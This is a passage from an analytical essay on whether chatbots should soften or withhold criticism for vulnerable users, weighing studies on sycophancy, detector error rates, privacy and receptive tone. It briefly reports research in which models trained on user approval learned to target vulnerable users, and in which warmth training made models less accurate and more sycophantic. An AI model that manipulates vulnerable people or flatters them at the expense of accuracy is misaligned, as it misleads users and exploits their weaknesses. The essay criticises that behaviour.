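The best argument for holding back applies to criticism that hurts and has no use. Le and Chopik (2025) note in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that honest feedback helps people grow, especially when they can take it in. They add that honesty can damage relationships and wellbeing when it does unnecessary harm, such as when you tell people you don't like their gift or their cooking, and that a kind lie may then have some value. Similarly, a man who shows a chatbot the eulogy he gave for his mother yesterday gains nothing from hearing that the middle section dragged.

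But much criticism is useful, and fragile users may need it most. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike chatbots, argues that a chatbot's agreement is especially harmful to people whose judgement is limited by immaturity, cognitive decline, acute distress or a lack of other sources, because the chatbot's apparent authority makes its agreement look like evidence. The harm usually doesn't show at the time, so neither the user nor the company may notice it. The framework therefore calls for chatbots to be honest rather than withhold criticism, even when this makes users less satisfied.

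People may also overestimate how badly criticism will go. In experiments by Levine and Cohen, reported in UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, honesty was more pleasant and brought participants closer to others than people expected. In one experiment, participants had to give negative feedback to someone close to them. A friend's criticism differs from a chatbot's, and the experiments did not test fragile people separately. Still, developers may make the same mistake when they imagine how a fragile user would react.

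Withholding criticism is also paternalistic. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes a conflict between doing good and respecting people's choices, in which overriding a request undermines autonomy and trust, while going along with everything neglects a duty of care. A chatbot that stays silent about the forecast fails on both counts, because the café owner asked for an opinion and needed a correction. The paper also treats vulnerability as arising from a particular situation rather than as a lasting trait. If a chatbot stored the label "fragile" after a user's bad week, it could go on hiding criticism from her long after she had recovered.

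Defenders can adopt a narrower version of the position, in which the chatbot drops only useless criticism and postpones the rest when someone is in crisis. OpenAI's suggested reply to a suicidal user fits this version, since it doesn't argue about whether the user has let everyone down. But postponing a criticism changes only the manner of the pushback, as long as the chatbot eventually makes the criticism. The position is then limited to the few cases in which criticism can no longer change anything.

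### Adaptation only on request

If the café owner writes "go easy on me today", the chatbot doesn't have to guess at her self-esteem. She knows what she has asked for and can take it back. OpenAI gives the opposite example of a user who asks the model to roast them, and wants the model to generally do it.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly for adapting models to individuals, provided the systems are transparent enough to audit, open to challenge and correction, and bounded by universal standards. A user's explicit request meets the first two conditions more easily than a model's inference about what the user wants.

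The people who most need criticism may be the least likely to ask for it. In the research on AI feedback described earlier, people asked for feedback far more often after a success than after a failure. Someone with a delusion may ask a chatbot to stop doubting him. Even people who want correction in general may not want it about their own plans. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 percent wished AI were better at offering other viewpoints and corrective information. But in the German experiment on rejecting negative feedback, people who said they wanted to know their weaknesses were more defensive than the others.

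If candour is the default, nobody has to ask for it, which solves part of this problem. Users could freely change how the model delivers a criticism, but they could turn the criticism off only by asking explicitly, and not at all where silence would be dangerous. This is close to OpenAI's rules. It differs from letting the model infer how to deliver criticism mainly when a user has mentioned that she is anxious but hasn't asked for a change.

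A request for candour also has limits, because some questions have no right answer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic paternalism" for a system that puts its own judgement in place of the user's on such questions. A chatbot can dispute whether the café can pay its rent, which is a matter of fact, but whether to risk her savings on something she has wanted for twenty years is up to her. If the chatbot keeps arguing about that choice, it is pressuring her.

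### What happens when the detector is wrong

Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are vulnerable. A detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged users, or about 30 percent, are vulnerable. As with the estimates of psychosis among ChatGPT users, false alarms are common because most users don't have the condition.

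Whether that is acceptable depends on what the chatbot does with a flag. Let *b* be the average benefit of different treatment to a vulnerable user, and *c* the average cost to a user flagged by mistake. Flagging does more good than harm only if

40*b* > 95*c*, or *b* > 2.4*c*

When the chatbot only softens its tone, *c* is small. The 95 people flagged by mistake read a kinder reply than they needed, and a few may find it patronising. The benefit to a vulnerable user doesn't have to be large to outweigh that.

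When the chatbot withholds a criticism, *c* is the loss of a correction. Suppose the criticism is right and people would accept it 34 percent of the time, the rate at which people accepted correct advice in Berger and colleagues' data. Withholding it from all 135 flagged users would then leave about 46 of them with a mistake they would have corrected. About 32 of those 46 were not vulnerable, but the other 14 were, and they would lose the correction too. This makes *b* smaller than it looks, and it could be negative if the mistake is serious.

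Softening a criticism can also make people miss it, but far fewer than withholding it would. If one reader in 20 overlooked the point of a softened reply, about 7 of the 135 would miss it, while withholding would keep it from all 135. A user who finds a reply vague can ask for clarification, but she has no reason to ask about a problem that the chatbot never mentioned.

With the same figures, softening every reply would reach the 10 vulnerable users whom the detector missed, but the one reader in 20 who misses the point of a gentle reply would now amount to 50 people. Softening every reply is therefore the better policy only if gentle replies are nearly as clear as blunt ones.

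### Privacy and manipulation

Someone who asks a chatbot about rent hasn't agreed to let it estimate her self-esteem. If the system stores its guess, other people, such as an employer who runs the account, might see it. She can hardly object to a wrong guess that she doesn't know about.

Withholding criticism from a user who seems fragile works only if she doesn't know about it. If the chatbot admitted it, that would probably hurt her more than the criticism would have. Withholding therefore can't meet the conditions that the case for personalised models depends on, which are that users know how the model adapts to them and can challenge it. A chatbot can admit to softening a criticism with much less harm, since "I put that gently because you said you were nervous" is a normal thing to tell someone.

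Some protections, such as sending a suicidal user to a crisis line, require a chatbot to notice how the user is doing. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that rules China finalised in 2026 oblige providers of humanlike chatbots to protect vulnerable users, which requires some way of recognising them. So the privacy argument is stronger against keeping permanent profiles of users than against responding to what a user has said in the current conversation.

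Information about a user's weakness can also be used to manipulate them. A chatbot could use a profile showing that someone fears rejection to correct her kindly, but a companion app could use the same profile to choose the plea that will keep her online. This can happen without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that models trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out the vulnerable ones.

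Users can't always tell manipulation from kindness. In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, published a list of 37 manipulative design patterns for chatbots. One of them, "selective framing", means choosing information to shape what a user believes, for example by reinforcing their existing views. A chatbot that keeps quiet about a bad forecast to spare the owner's feelings does this too, and she can't tell whether it did so for her sake or to keep her subscription.

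A ban on adapting to users would remove the stored labels, which amount to a ready-made list of people to exploit. It wouldn't remove the danger, since a capable model can still infer a good deal about a user from a few messages.

### Can a model soften its tone and keep its judgement?

The fall in accuracy among models trained to be warmer, described earlier, is more worrying because the training was meant to change only their style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained the models on real chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style, with the aim of keeping the content the same. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they also simply instructed two models to be warm. Accuracy fell then too, but by a smaller amount and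 less consistently.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a way to avoid much of the problem. They studied conversational receptiveness, a style in which people disagree while showing that they have considered the other person's view. Speakers do this by acknowledging that view, stressing points of agreement, hedging their claims and phrasing things positively.

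The researchers gave models stories from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Each model judged every story twice, once as told by the person involved and once retold neutrally in the third person. A score of 0.5 means that the model was no easier on people who told their own story. Each 0.01 above that means that the cases where it was easier on them outnumber the cases where it was harder by two more in every hundred. These are the scores for two models:

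| | Normal reply | Told to be more receptive | Judged first, then rewrote the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive shifted their verdicts in the user's favour. Before the instruction, cases where Claude was harder on the storyteller outnumbered cases where it was easier by 6 in 100. Afterwards, the easier cases outnumbered the harder ones by 12 in 100. When the models wrote their answer first and then reworded it, they became much more receptive, but their verdicts hardly changed.

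So a model can separate tone from substance, at least when judging quarrels between people, if it decides the substance first. Isley and colleagues tested only whether the verdict depended on whose side of the story the model heard. They did not test whether the method still works when the user says she is depressed, the condition that did the most damage in the work by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Will the reader still notice the criticism?

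A reader can miss a criticism even when it is in the text. In *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, Schaerer and Swaab (2019) surveyed 173 managers and 566 employees at a non-profit organisation. Employees took their appraisals to be more positive than their managers expected them to, and the gap was larger for worse appraisals. The managers had overestimated how clearly they spoke, rather than deliberately hiding anything. Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) examined this pattern in six studies with 1,883 people in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*.

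The gap disappeared when researchers warned managers that employees would probably see the evaluation differently, and also when employees asked for feedback "as accurately as possible". A user might likewise get a clear verdict from a chatbot by asking for one, though these studies covered only people.

Doctors soften bad news by understating how likely it is. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the example of a doctor who says a tumour is "possibly" malignant but means "probably". Patients often understand what the doctor means, but those who take the word literally are misled. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review of such cases, concludes that the confusion can be useful when the stakes are low but dangerous when they are high, as in choosing a treatment.

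Softening replies only for some users could mislead them. Patients can read a doctor's "possibly" as "probably" because they know that doctors tend to understate. If a chatbot understated its doubts only to people it classed as fragile, they wouldn't know to make the same adjustment. Users would find a consistent manner easier to learn, just as regular users may learn to discount a chatbot's praise.

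The ingredients of a receptive style are not equally risky. Consider two gentle replies to the café owner:

- "I can see why you expect a full room, because the street is busy at lunchtime. The forecast is still far too high, and at a realistic level of trade the rent would use up your savings within a year."
- "This is a lovely plan, and it might possibly be worth revisiting the forecast at some point."

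The first acknowledges her view and then states the problem in full. The second hedges so much that she could reasonably do nothing. A developer who wants the model to be gentle with everyone should therefore have it acknowledge users' views freely and hedge only where it is unsure.

Isley and colleagues found that receptive rewrites of people's Reddit comments kept the original verdict in 97.9 percent of cases. That doesn't show what an upset reader would take from a rewrite that kept the verdict. Researchers could find out by asking readers afterwards what the reply had said about the forecast. Schaerer and Swaab similarly advise managers to have employees put the feedback in their own words.

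### Would a better manner for everyone be enough?

Developers would have much less need to sort users if a gentle and clear manner suited nearly everyone. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested different manners with 1,035 American adults. Participants gave their views on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, energy policy and the budget deficit, then explained their most extreme view in at least three sentences. A chatbot then argued against that view. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

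In the first experiment, with 508 Democrats and Republicans, the chatbot argued in one of three ways. A blunt version avoided any sign of openness to the other view. A receptive version hedged and acknowledged the participant's position, and a third version added active listening, mainly by asking questions. A control group chatted about firefighters. The second experiment, with 527 people chosen to resemble the US population, left out the receptive version without active listening.

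Across the two experiments, the blunt chatbot made people's opinions less extreme than the firefighter chat did (d = 0.28). The chatbot that was receptive and asked questions had almost the same effect, but did better in other ways:

| Outcome for the receptive chatbot that asked questions | Compared with the firefighter chat (d) | Compared with the blunt chatbot (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinions | 0.27 | About 0 |
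| Warmer feelings towards people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | – | 1.35 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | – | 0.29 |

People who talked to the receptive chatbot were much more willing to talk to it again than people who talked to the blunt one. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the receptive group would be more willing about 83 percent of the time. This matters for pushback because users who leave after one objection won't hear the next. The blunt chatbot also seems to have left people colder towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did.

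Participants used more receptive language when they answered the receptive chatbots. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports that when researchers trained one person in this style, that person's political opponent also used it more. But Hruschka and Appel found that the habit didn't carry over when participants later answered another person about a different topic.

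These results don't show how much the receptive wording achieved without the questions. Only the first experiment tested the wording separately, and its groups did not differ significantly in how far their opinions moved. The receptive wording did leave people feeling warmer towards opponents than the blunt wording did. But the blunt chatbot was also told to sound closed to other views, so it was harsher than one that states a disagreement plainly.

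Hruschka and Appel tested whether people's attitudes to AI or humility about their own views affected how far their opinions moved, and found no detectable effect of either. The researchers did not measure self-esteem or ask whether anyone felt hurt, so the experiments can't show that a better manner protects fragile users in particular.

Most current chatbots may already be largely receptive when they disagree with users. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare replies that told someone they were in the wrong with more receptive versions of the same replies. On a seven-point scale of quality, receptive rewrites of Reddit users' comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals. Rewrites of AI replies scored only 0.13 points higher, probably because the originals were already much more receptive than the human comments. The participants were judging advice to somebody else, and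 people may feel differently about criticism of themselves.

A better manner for everyone can make sorting unnecessary even if it helps some people more than others. Take these invented wellbeing scores after a criticism:

| | Blunt manner | Gentle manner |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | 40 | 50 |
| High self-esteem | 60 | 62 |

The gentle manner helps the low group by 10 points and the high group by 2. Self-esteem is a moderator here, but the chatbot doesn't need to know a user's self-esteem, because both groups do better with the gentle manner. Sorting users by self-esteem would help only if the high group did worse with the gentle manner, say at 55. That would be the qualitative interaction described at the start, and evidence of it is much rarer. The small experiment on wise feedback showed no such reversal.

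Some people prefer bluntness, and they can ask for it, so the model doesn't have to infer anything about their mental state. Cases where the content itself hurts are harder. A kinder tone might not prevent the lower self-efficacy that Li and colleagues found after an AI's criticism. Nobody has yet given people with high and low self-esteem the same true criticism in a blunt and a gentle version, then checked how they felt and whether they understood it.
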